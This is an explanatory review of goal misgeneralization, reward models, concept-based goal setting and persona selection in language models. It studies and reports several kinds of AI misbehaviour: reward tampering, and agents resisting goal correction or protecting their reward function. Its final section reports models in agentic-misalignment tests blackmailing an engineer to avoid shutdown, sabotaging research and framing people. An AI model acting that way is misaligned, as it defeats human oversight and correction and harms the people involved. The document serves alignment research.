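A planner has also made a similar mistake in practice. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) trained reward models for an agent that had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap. In training, the agent started near the goal and rarely came near the trap. Reward models that learned only from this experience wrongly predicted that continuing up and to the right, past the goal and towards the trap, was good. In the test, the agents started near the trap and failed 75% of the time.

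Reward models that learn from human preferences have the same weakness. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that irrelevant features, inconsistent preferences and missing information about the state could all make it worse. Policies that optimized such reward models moved into unfamiliar situations, where predicted reward was high but true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion" and compares it with CoinRun.

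### Correcting the goal in one place

Moving the evaluation into a reward model therefore does not prevent goal misgeneralization, but it could make the mistake easier to correct. If a developer corrects a PPO agent's critic, the actor still moves right until further training changes it. A planner uses its reward model for every choice, so a correction to that model affects the planner's next choice.

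The correction may need very little information. In Armstrong and colleagues' work, a person could look at one typical picture for each candidate reward and pick the one with the coin. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the moved coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent trained on the average of the two candidates. Both figures come from trained policies, so they do not measure how well a planner would do with the corrected reward. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard to check.

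Correcting a policy with further training can leave traces of its old goal. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then another. After the second stage, the agents were still drawn to features of the first object, even when those features were no longer part of the goal. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents also came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Retraining a reward model might have similar effects, since it is also a neural network, but Brown and Young tested only policies.

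The advantage also depends on the world model. MuZero's hidden state could represent the coin and the wall identically, just as it could pellets and cheese. If it did, changing the reward model alone could not make the agent distinguish them.

### Testing the goal on imagined states

A developer can also look for the mistake before the agent acts. Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, trains several reward models on the same data. It then uses a model of the environment to generate situations on which the reward models disagree, situations with very high or very low predicted reward, and situations unlike any a person has labelled. A person labels these situations, and the reward models learn from the labels. In CoinRun, a search for high predicted reward might produce a picture of a bare wall, which a person would label as worthless.

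In the task with the trap, ReQueST's reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the planner that used it never entered one. The researchers used simulated people, who always gave correct labels.

Two problems could keep ReQueST from working in CoinRun. First, its reward models differ only in their random starting points, and Langosco and colleagues found that agents with different random starting points learned the same proxy. If every reward model assigns more reward to the wall than to the coin, ReQueST will find no disagreement among them. Second, the imagined states must include a coin away from the wall, and a world model trained on the original levels would have had no examples of one. In the trap task, ReQueST succeeded only when the researchers let it generate positions the agent could not reach under the learned dynamics, but in a car-racing game it did best when limited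 to realistic sequences.

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tested ReQueST with real people. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring a simulated arena with apples, which trained the world model, and 10 hours rating imagined video clips, which trained the reward model. In a version with a cliff edge, the resulting planner ate two of the three apples on average. The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training an agent with cached values on the true rewards, and most of the falls were contractors' mistakes. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) describes a similar, more recent method in which people compare imagined sequences and also give reasons related to safety.

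### When there is no separate actor

An exact planner with a reward model has no trained actor that could learn its own proxy. If its reward model rewarded reaching the wall, the planner would stop there even if it could pass through, and someone who inspected the reward model would correctly predict this.

Real planners are approximate. The planner of Rahtz and colleagues compared only 128 random action sequences at a time. A learned policy guides MuZero's search, and an actor chooses Dreamer's actions, so either system could show the mismatch that Langosco and colleagues found. If a planner searches only a few steps ahead and relies on a critic that has learned to assign high value to the wall, even a correct reward model will not make it turn back for a distant coin.

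Some planners first propose a target state and then work out how to reach it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* argues that a component that rejects bad targets reduces goal misgeneralization in such agents. The component checks whether the agent can reach a target, so it would not reject a worthless target that is easy to reach, such as a wall.

### Reward models that have learned values

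The planner in the Keys and Chests example avoids useless keys because its reward model scores only chests. A reward model that learns from people's choices may score keys too. Someone who compares two short clips may prefer the one in which the agent picks up a key, because the key could open a chest later.

The usual method of fitting a reward model assumes that people judge only what happens in a clip. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that if they also judge what is likely to follow, the learned reward includes some of the value of the clip's final state. In the extreme case, where each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method recovers the value function up to a constant, so the agent has a cached value where its designers intended a reward model.

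Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. Suppose a trip to a goal takes 100 steps, including one at a gate, where the reward is −1, and one at the goal, where the reward is 20. Repeating the trip earns (20 − 1)/100 = 0.19 points per step. If the learned reward at the gate is 1 instead of −1, the trip appears to earn 0.21 points per step, while staying at the gate appears to earn 1. An agent that maximizes the learned reward will stay at the gate forever, actually losing 1 point per step.

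Rahtz and colleagues had to guard against a mild form of this problem. Their contractors gave higher ratings as the agent approached an apple, so the best plan would have been to walk up to an apple and stand there. The researchers added a hand-written bonus for eating it.

### Better predictions in the service of a bad goal

A better world model can make the outcome worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned world model and a learned reward model. Improving the world model would probably reduce capability failures. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the agent will also plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

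Suppose the reward model gives a high score to an outcome that does 20 points of damage. An agent with poor predictions reaches that outcome 40% of the time and does 8 points of damage on average. An agent with better predictions reaches it 95% of the time and does 19 points on average. The second agent would look like an improvement in a test of general skill.

The argument is sound, and it also applies to agents without an explicit world model, because any gain in skill serves whatever goal the agent has. The extra training in prediction that helped MuZero in new levels cannot be expected to correct a wrong goal, so developers of planners need to test the reward model separately. A better world model could make those tests more informative by producing more realistic imagined situations.

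### Training that separates the goal from its proxy

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of a remedy so far. Its analysis starts from the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. If that share is only 1% and scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 0.01 on average, and ordinary training may never remove such a small loss.

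Their alternative uses *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that follows the proxy can have a regret close to 1 when the adversary picks only levels where the proxy and the true goal conflict. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average score is within ε of the best possible for any mixture of the available levels.

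They tested this in three simple mazes. In two of them, ordinary training on randomly generated levels led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the proxy from the intended goal. In the third, 1% was enough. In one maze, where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. When the researchers gave the most flexible adversary the exact best score for each level, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%.

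When the same adversary had to estimate the best possible score from the highest score the agent had achieved so far, it did worse than ordinary training in a version of Keys and Chests. In levels with few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so the adversary underestimated the agent's regret.

To use this method, designers must be able to create levels that expose the proxy and to reward the agent correctly in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a world model could supply such levels. But a learned reward model could not safely supply the rewards if it had the same proxy as the agent.

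In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to judge an agent's behaviour. They first trained the agent in mazes with cheese in or near the top right corner, then paused training and showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of its behaviour. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the examples did not distinguish the cheese from its location. It then compared pairs of the agent's attempts in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

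Training runs varied the size of the region where the cheese could appear, and the method improved results in new mazes for 7 of the 10 sizes. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the same place during training. In 77% of cases, GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself.

The failure with a fixed location shows that correcting a policy's reward may not correct the policy. In mazes where going to the corner always leads to the cheese, even a perfect reward model would give the agent no reason to change. A planner could use the corrected reward model in the new maze, where the cheese is not in the corner.

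### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to compare goal misgeneralization in agents that differ only in where their evaluations come from. Langosco and colleagues, Brown and Young, Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and Nait El Barj and Sautory all trained PPO agents. Rahtz and colleagues compared a planner with an agent that used cached values, but they counted unsafe acts and did not distinguish pursuing a proxy from pursuing the intended goal. The argument for a reward model is therefore based mostly on how the agents are built.

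Researchers could test this in CoinRun by training a PPO agent and a planner on the same levels, with the coin always beside the wall, and then moving the coin. If the planner ran past the coin as often as the PPO agent did, its reward model would have learned a proxy too. The researchers could then label a few pictures of bare walls and distant coins, give both agents the same labels, and measure how much more training each needed before it went for the coin. They could also make the wall permeable to see whether the planner's behaviour matched its reward model when the PPO actor's behaviour did not match its critic.

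## Setting goals by selecting concepts in the world model

In CoinRun, the training reward did not distinguish the coin from the wall. Training a world model on more varied levels would encourage it to represent them separately, because it would have to predict images in which only one of them appears. Several researchers have proposed using such concepts to set an agent's goal. The agent first forms concepts by learning to predict the world. The developers then find the concept they want it to pursue and assign it a high value directly, instead of hoping that reward will pick it out.

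### Byrnes's plan

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, proposed a plan of this kind for model-based agents in 2023. The plan is for a future *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. This AGI would have learning algorithms like the brain's, a world model, and a separate value function that scores its thoughts, including the plans it imagines.

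Developers would first train the agent only for capability, until it had learned from human language what people mean by "human flourishing". They would then find the internal activity that corresponds to this concept and edit the value function to give that activity a very high value. They might also set the value of everything else to zero. The critic would still store the value, and the agent would still apply it to each predicted outcome, but the value would come from a person's edit instead of past reward.

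Byrnes compares this to someone whose hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The admirer soon likes moon posters and the idea of flying to the moon, because the moon is part of those thoughts too. As a simple model, he assumes that a thought's value is a weighted average of the values of its parts:

$$V(\text{thought}) = \sum_i w_i\,v_i$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the value of concept *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its share of the thought. Suppose the thought of a moon poster is 50% moon, 30% poster and 20% white circle. If posters have a value of 1 and the other two concepts have a value of 0, the thought has a value of 0.3. Raising the moon's value to 10 raises the thought's value to 5.3, even though the value of posters is still 1.

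This kind of average has a flaw, because the thought of a villain blowing up the moon also contains the moon. Byrnes suggests that such a thought has two steps, with the moon present in the first and absent in the second, and that the change between them determines the thought's value. The formula for temporal-difference learning without discounting then gives the moon's disappearance a value of 0 + 0 − 10 = −10. Byrnes says he is unsure of the details.

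Byrnes himself called the plan mediocre. He had no strong reason to believe it would work or fail, and he knew of nothing better.

### Retargeting a search

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had already described a similar idea, which he called "retarget the search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Byrnes's agent has a value function that its designers built and can locate, whereas Wentworth considers a network that learned to plan during training without being designed to.

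Wentworth's proposal assumes that the network contains two things. The first is a usable concept of what the developers want, such as the user's intentions. Its presence would follow from some version of the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because the concepts reflect real patterns in the world. The second is a general-purpose search, a process that can look for ways to reach many different goals. Developers would find both and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth expects that they would have to repeat this during training, to keep a partly formed search from becoming aimed at a bad goal.

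If this method worked, the developers would choose the agent's goal themselves, so training could not leave the agent with a proxy for that goal. They would still have to choose well, and Wentworth does not think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubts the second assumption. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he argues that search is inefficient compared with learned shortcuts. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of its work is generating those plans, and changing how it chooses among them might accomplish little.

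Wentworth replies that some shortcuts work for any goal. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the target, which is a useful guide wherever the target is. Another commenter points to the chess program Stockfish, whose shortcuts are specific to winning and would not help a player who wanted to own as many pawns as possible.

Shah also doubts that anyone could retarget an adult's search, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thinks it would basically work, since people regularly take on very varied tasks in their jobs, though the result would be quite unlike a normal human. By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a network could have the kind of search Wentworth describes, but still expected real systems to be more specialized.

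Experiments with planners give both sides some support. Sobal and colleagues switched a planner from reaching places to fleeing a pursuer just by reversing its score, but they had written the search themselves. MuZero's search, by contrast, depends heavily on a policy trained for the original goal. Retargeting is therefore much more plausible when designers build the search than when they have to find one inside a trained network.

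### Does prediction build better concepts?

In 2024 Seth Herd, a colleague of Byrnes, grouped these two plans with a third, in which developers tell a language-model agent its goal in words, and called the category *goals selected from learned knowledge*. To explain how this differs from reward training, Herd imagines teaching an alien about kindness. The teacher could show the alien many examples of kind acts and hope that it did not learn something slightly different, such as charity. A teacher who could read the alien's mind would find it easier to wait until the alien thought about kindness and then signal "that!"

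Herd's main argument for the category is that prediction provides a richer training signal than reward. An agent that predicts a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels compares its prediction with 12,288 numbers at every step, while its reward is a single number, often zero. Prediction also needs no human labels, so the agent can learn from far more varied experience, and this variety separates a goal from its proxies.

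Training in prediction helped both DreamerV3 and MuZero, which is good evidence for the first half of this argument. But a richer signal does not help a model distinguish two things that the data never separate. For example, Nam and colleagues' world models learned the experts' habits along with the effects of actions.

Those experiments also measured agents' performance, not whether a goal attached to a predicted concept would generalize better than one learned from reward. A fair test would give two agents the same varied experience, train one with reward, attach value to a chosen concept in the other's world model, and then test both in situations where the goal and its proxy differ. No published experiment appears to have done this.

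A reader of Herd's proposal objected that reward training may also work by selecting among concepts if the network already has many of them, in which case the two approaches differ less than they seem to. The remaining difference would be that developers using Herd's approach know which concept they are choosing, while those using reward training find out later.

### The right concept or a lookalike

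To know what goal they are choosing, developers must identify the concept correctly. Byrnes suggests showing the agent videos and recording what is active inside it when a character says "human flourishing". But the active concept could instead be "someone saying the words 'human flourishing'", or "someone saying them in a video". An agent that valued one of these might fill the world with recordings of the phrase.

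Byrnes replies that the developers should check a candidate concept before using it, by studying when it is active and what it connects to. For instance, they could show the agent a thriving village where nobody mentions flourishing, and a prison where a guard gives a speech about it. The intended concept should be active for the village, and the lookalike for the speech. Like moving the coin away from the wall, this check depends on somebody thinking of the right test. Byrnes adds that the agent must learn that the real world is real and videos are only videos, which might take some training in a robot body.

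Some concepts are harder to find in the world model than others. Developers could instead choose "I am being helpful and accepting correction", but to find that concept they would have to catch the agent being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its behaviour whether it is sincere or pretending. "Human flourishing" doesn't have this problem because the agent can learn it by watching other people. Byrnes also avoids very abstract targets, such as what humanity would want if it were wiser, because he could not say which real situations would match them.

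### Concepts that come apart

Even the right concept may fail later, because concepts combine features that usually occur together. Suppose the agent's concept of flourishing responds to the average of four features: health, friendship, achievement and pleasure. In its training data, a good life scores about 0.8 on each, so the average is 0.8. The agent then invents a drug that raises pleasure to 5, far beyond anything in the data, and reduces the other three to zero. The average is now 1.25, so the agent prefers a world of drugged people. The designers attached value to the right concept, but it stopped matching what they meant by it once the drug separated pleasure from the other features.

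Byrnes has no solution to this. As the agent learns and the world changes, it will have to decide what it now cares about, and the plan gives people no control over how it decides. The agent might, for example, prevent humans from changing themselves into something better, because the result would no longer match its concept of a human. Herd raises a related problem. If any part of the network keeps learning, the internal activity that the value is attached to can come to represent a different concept from the one the developers chose. He would therefore let people keep control of the agent and correct it, and give it a simpler goal, such as doing what its users mean and checking with them.

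Wentworth is more hopeful, because he expects the new concepts an AI develops to be ones people could learn, just as someone from a desert can learn what snow is. Byrnes answered with the example of an *em*, a person's mind running on a computer. Someone who has just heard of ems understands the concept but still has to work out whether to care about them, partly by noticing how they instinctively react to the idea. An agent without such reactions would lack part of what people use to extend their values to new cases.

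### Useful steps that compete with the goal

If the agent values only human flourishing, it may not charge its battery. A perfect planner would see that charging eventually leads to more flourishing, but a real agent can't trace every connection. Byrnes therefore expects that it would need to cache some value for useful steps. After the developers' edit, the old values could fade while the agent learned new ones for whatever helped people flourish.

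But then the agent values charging, money and to-do lists as well as flourishing, and nothing in it marks which of these it values only as means. On reflection, it might decide that it cares about the means. The agents that kept collecting useless keys show that something like this can happen.

Byrnes replies that a useful step should get less value than the goal it serves, so flourishing would probably remain the strongest value. But under his own formula, a plan that involves the strongest value can still lose if that value is a small part of the thought. Suppose flourishing is worth 100 and money 50. A plan to open a clinic is 40% about flourishing, and its other parts have no value, so it scores 40. A plan that is only about making money scores 50, so the agent prefers it. Byrnes, however, hopes only that the agent's concern for flourishing will not disappear altogether.

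### The pointers problem

These objections assume that the agent's world model contains what people value. Wentworth questions this assumption in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People value things they infer but never observe directly, such as a stranger's happiness, so their values depend on *latent variables* in their own models of the world. Yet they want the stranger to *be* happy, not just to seem happy.

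Suppose an AI learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person will rank a world lower if its picture shows mass graves. The AI may conclude that killings are acceptable as long as they stay hidden, and so learn to improve the person's estimate of the world instead of the world itself.

Asking the AI to improve the real thing assumes that such a thing exists. If someone values the happiness of ghosts, nothing in an accurate world model corresponds to what they value. An AI that adopts the person's model will predict badly, because the model contains ghosts. If the AI uses its own model instead, the person's values may not refer to anything in it. Wentworth thinks that many human concepts do correspond to something outside the human mind. The concept of a tree, for instance, refers to a pattern that helps any observer predict the world,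 so even an alien could recognize it. "Human flourishing" probably corresponds to something real less clearly than "tree" does, but more clearly than "ghost" does.

To predict people well, an agent would also have to represent what they believe about flourishing, just as it would need a concept of ghosts to predict who avoids graveyards. This makes Byrnes's choice harder, because the agent may have both its own category of flourishing and a model of what people mean by the word. Selecting its own category might leave out something people care about, while selecting the model of what people mean would preserve their mistakes.

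*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) tries to avoid choosing a concept by hand. In this proposal, the agent's world model learns only to predict. A separate program finds a particular person, the operator, within that model and works out which utility function *U* (a rule that scores outcomes) best explains what the operator would do. The agent then searches for plans that score well by that rule. The probability of each candidate is:

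$$P(U) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr[\text{a random policy does at least as well as the operator, by } U]}$$

*K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. The formula favours simple goals that the operator pursues well. A goal gains a factor of 1,000 if only one random policy in 1,000 would do as well at it as the operator, but loses a factor of 1,024 if it takes 10 more bits to describe.

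The proposal lists many of its own weaknesses. Nobody knows how to find a person, or any other agent, inside a neural network. The program might pick out a chess computer or a thermostat instead, since these pursue simple goals very well. And people may not act enough like maximizers for any simple rule to describe what they want. One of its three authors concluded that the main problem was instead that learned parts of the system might develop goals of their own.

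### Tampering with the reward

Even if the developers attach value to the right concept, a capable agent might be able to change its own values or deceive itself about the world. *Reward tampering* means getting more reward by interfering with whatever produces it instead of doing the task.

Suppose the box with the lever and the chain also has a switch that rewires the animal to value an empty tray at 1,000. An animal that wants as much future reward as possible, however it arises, will flip the switch. An animal that judges predicted outcomes by its *current* values predicts that flipping the switch will lead to an empty tray, scores that 0, and presses the lever for 10 instead.

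In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed that an agent's utility should depend on its learned model of the environment rather than directly on its observations, so that it would gain nothing by fooling its own senses. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that an idealized agent has no reason to make harmful changes to its own goals if it foresees their effects and judges them by its current goals. Byrnes applies the same argument to someone who loves the moon. That person would not want to be rewired into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling is the moon, because that plan does not involve the real moon.

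The argument holds only if the evaluation is about the outcome. A reward model that learned to predict the reward signal itself would give the switch a score of 1,000. A critic that kept learning from reward would also be at risk, since one accidental flip would teach it that the switch is very good. Judging by current values also creates a problem if developers plan to correct the agent's goal, because the agent can foresee the correction, which may look like damage by its current values. In later work, Everitt and colleagues described conditions under which such an agent has a reason to protect its reward function from change.

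### Wanting diamonds or wanting a high score

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that a common planner design encourages a different kind of cheating. One part of the agent proposes plans, another grades them, and the agent aims for the highest grade. If the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent aims for high estimates rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader serves its goal as well as one that produces diamonds.

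Turner imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she made him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, he would have a reason to look for ways to fool her. If she instead made him care about working hard, he might misjudge what counts as hard work, but he would have no wish to exploit the flaws in his own judgement. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, Turner argues that values of the second kind steer an agent's search instead of being what the search tries to maximize, so they do not need to withstand every possible trick. An agent that can reflect on its own thinking will also avoid thoughts likely to mislead it.

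Shah agrees that the second child is better if the mother succeeds, but asks how she would do it. She might accidentally produce a child who values difficulty, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse marks. Such a child pursues the wrong value directly, without fooling anyone. Shah thinks designers have to compare this risk with the risk of a fooled grader, and that Turner considers only one of them. Byrnes accepts part of Turner's argument, but says that although it is almost true by definition that an agent carries out the plans it evaluates highly, a planner need not *want* its evaluations to be high, as a hedonist wants to feel good.

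Turner is right that an agent should not have a motive to fool its own grader, but a planner without that motive can still pick a plan that it overrates. Turner's advice to consider fewer and more sensible plans has some experimental support, since search worked much better in Hu and Xu's tests when it stayed close to familiar behaviour. Nobody has yet shown that agents reliably avoid misleading thoughts by reflecting on their own values.

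Under Byrnes's proposal, an agent would have little reason to stimulate its own "flourishing" neurons, because the thought of doing so has little to do with people flourishing. It could still choose a plan that matched the concept of flourishing unusually well for the wrong reasons, as in the drug example.

### What would make a variable "the values"?

All these plans need somebody to connect a concept to the agent's choices. Wentworth and Byrnes have discussed how this connection could arise in a person. Wentworth suggested that people have a model of their own reward, and that their values are a variable inside that model. This would explain why someone can expect heroin to feel extremely rewarding without valuing it. Their model can represent heroin as hacking the reward, which separates the reward from their values.

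Byrnes asked what would mark that variable, rather than some other one, as the values that control decisions. The world model of a young child or a fish might not even contain a suitable variable. He thinks the world model is in the cortex and the value function is separate, in the striatum. Adults may also have a representation of their values in their world model, but it doesn't control their choices, just as their mental picture of an arm doesn't lift a cup.

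Wentworth guessed that the part of the brain that models values has some built-in structure, though he could not say what. He also changed his mind about what directly controls a decision. He concluded that it can't be a person's values, or even their best estimate of them, because people sometimes knowingly act against their values.

Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange, because prediction alone gives an agent no reason to treat one variable differently from the rest. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (Byrnes, 2026) points out that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would keep making random moves however long it trained. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning entirely determines the competent behaviour of brains. A developer could edit an artificial agent to connect a variable to its evaluations, but in a brain that connection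 has to come from somewhere else.

### The brain's steering circuits

Byrnes answers that the brain has two parts. The *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts out knowing very little and learns throughout life. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists mostly of innate circuits that supply rewards and other training signals. Adam Marblestone, who has studied the brain's training signals since 2016, argues in the magazine Asterisk for investigating these circuits. He says AI researchers have largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but have explored only a few of the possible training signals.

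The steering subsystem has to solve a problem much like the one in Byrnes's plan. A person may feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, but no gene can specify which neurons will come to represent "a scientist I admire". Byrnes proposes that the learning subsystem contains circuits called *Thought Assessors*, each of which learns to predict a particular innate response from whatever the person is thinking. For example, innate circuits make a baby laugh when there are slight signs of danger but the baby is basically safe, as in tickling. An assessor learns which thoughts come before laughter, and over the years it extends the response to jokes and awkward moments. An innate reaction thus becomes attached to learned concepts without any circuit having to locate them in advance. The response of salt-deprived rats to the salt lever would fit such a mechanism.

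The advantage of this arrangement over a single edit by a developer is that the innate circuits keep correcting the assessors as concepts change. But those circuits recognize only simple signs, such as a face or a touch, so they could also attach value to a lookalike.

Marblestone cites several kinds of evidence. In mice, a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where an elaborate set of innate rules would have to be. Researchers have found specific hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and for mating. Fruit flies have about 20 types of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and these error signals fade when the bird sings to a mate. The songbird result is the most relevant because the signal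 depends on comparing the note with something the bird has learned. This evidence doesn't establish that Thought Assessors exist, and Marblestone says the theory's biology and algorithms remain incomplete. Testing the theory would probably require large brain-mapping projects and take more than a few years, and even a complete account might not apply to a superintelligence.

By the end of 2025, Byrnes had become less hopeful about both attaching value to a concept and copying human social instincts into the reward function. In *My AGI safety research* (2025), he describes them as two ends of a spectrum and finds severe problems with both. His main worry about attaching value to a concept is that the agent keeps learning, so its concepts and options change after the edit. He is also uneasy that the agent's motives would be unlike those of any person or animal that has ever lived. He suspects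 that social instincts may produce decent behaviour only in an agent that thinks at human speed and lives among others of similar power.

In the 2026 revision of his introductory series, Byrnes also warns against relying on people to inspect such an agent. Its world model could have millions of entries that need careful study, and they would keep changing. A company that paused its agent to examine them might lose to a competitor that didn't. The revision makes reward function design a research priority. For 2026, he planned to work towards either a reward function and training environment specific enough to write as pseudocode, or a proof that no solution exists.

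## Values from prediction and values from reward in language models

Nobody has built the agent in Byrnes's plan, but developers already train language models in a similar order. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of human writing. In *post-training*, developers shape its behavior with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate examples of good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own responses and rewards make the better ones more likely.

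A model that predicts human writing has to represent much of what people value, so researchers can use language models to compare values learned through prediction with values learned through reward.

### One network for predicting and acting

A pretrained language model is only loosely comparable to a planner, because it predicts text and not the outcomes of its own actions. The text may describe an action's consequences, but the model doesn't have to work them out before choosing its next word. Post-training turns this network into the policy by adjusting its weights, so no separate part holds the predictions or the values. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses a separate reward model, but usually only during training. Like the PPO actor in CoinRun, the finished assistant acts without it.

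Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both train the network to predict the next token, but on different text. Comparing them therefore tests the effect of the text's content and format rather than the effect of reward, which only reinforcement learning introduces.

### Which character is speaking

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

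This would explain *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code starts to express a wish to harm people. Suppose the network initially gives a 2% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 98% that it is honest. A malicious programmer adds a security hole that nobody asked for half the time, and an honest one does so 1% of the time. One example of insecure code raises the probability of malice to about 51%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters write it equally often, so the probability stays at 2%. Training does not literally perform this calculation, but models do respond in this way. They did not become broadly misaligned when researchers changed the prompts to request the insecure code.

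Training a model on statements about a character can also change the model's behaviour. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

There is also evidence from inside the networks. In GPT-4o, an internal feature that controls emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted, early in pretraining, directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and found that they could still strengthen or weaken the same traits after post-training. It concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it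 is expressed, with most of the suppression coming from a method called direct preference optimization. That adjustment still matters a great deal, because a model that can play a flatterer but almost never does is very different from one that usually does.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that pretrained models encode emotions in text as clearly as post-trained ones, and offers this as support for the account. This finding is weaker support, because a network can recognize anger without tending to act on it.

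Marks and colleagues caution that post-training creates some new internal representations, and that those reused from pre-training may simply be easier for current methods to find. They also leave open whether something other than the Assistant character could pursue goals of its own. There is good evidence that post-training draws heavily on what the model learned from prediction, but it doesn't show that the selected character explains everything an assistant does.

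### Changing what pretraining says about AI

If the Assistant draws on the AI characters in its training data, changing those characters should change its behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more learned from ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, in which the systems behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

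The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 scenarios. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The researchers had written documents to match some of the scenarios but not the rest. The table shows how often each model picked the bad option before any post-training.

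| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding examples of well-behaved AI to the training data helped much more than removing discussion of AI. All the models then had the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. When the prompt also included an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples picked the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

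However, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better behaved than the model trained on ordinary data. A simple version of the character-selection account would predict the reverse, because the first model had more bad characters to draw on. Tice and colleagues suggest that clear examples of bad behaviour may make it easier to target in post-training. That is plausible, but if bad examples can either harm or help, the account is less useful to developers deciding what to put in the data.

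Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training also worked. The final rate was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout, even though the late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. Both figures are for models without the added instruction.

The tests were simple scenarios with two options each. Scenarios in the first column averaged about 2,800 matching documents about good behaviour. Results on the other scenarios show that the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions, but those scenarios had the same format and similar subjects. The documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, and the experiment included no reinforcement learning after pretraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses a similar design, built around a constitution of 35 articles. Its models also go through identical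 fine-tuning, so differences between them come from pretraining.

### Training on the test and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies the same issue in Anthropic's models. In the company's tests of *agentic misalignment*, a model works as an agent in a fictional organization and can further its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaging a competitor's research or framing someone for a crime. Claude 4 models sometimes did such things.

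The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat and did not cover agents that use tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which was one sign of this.

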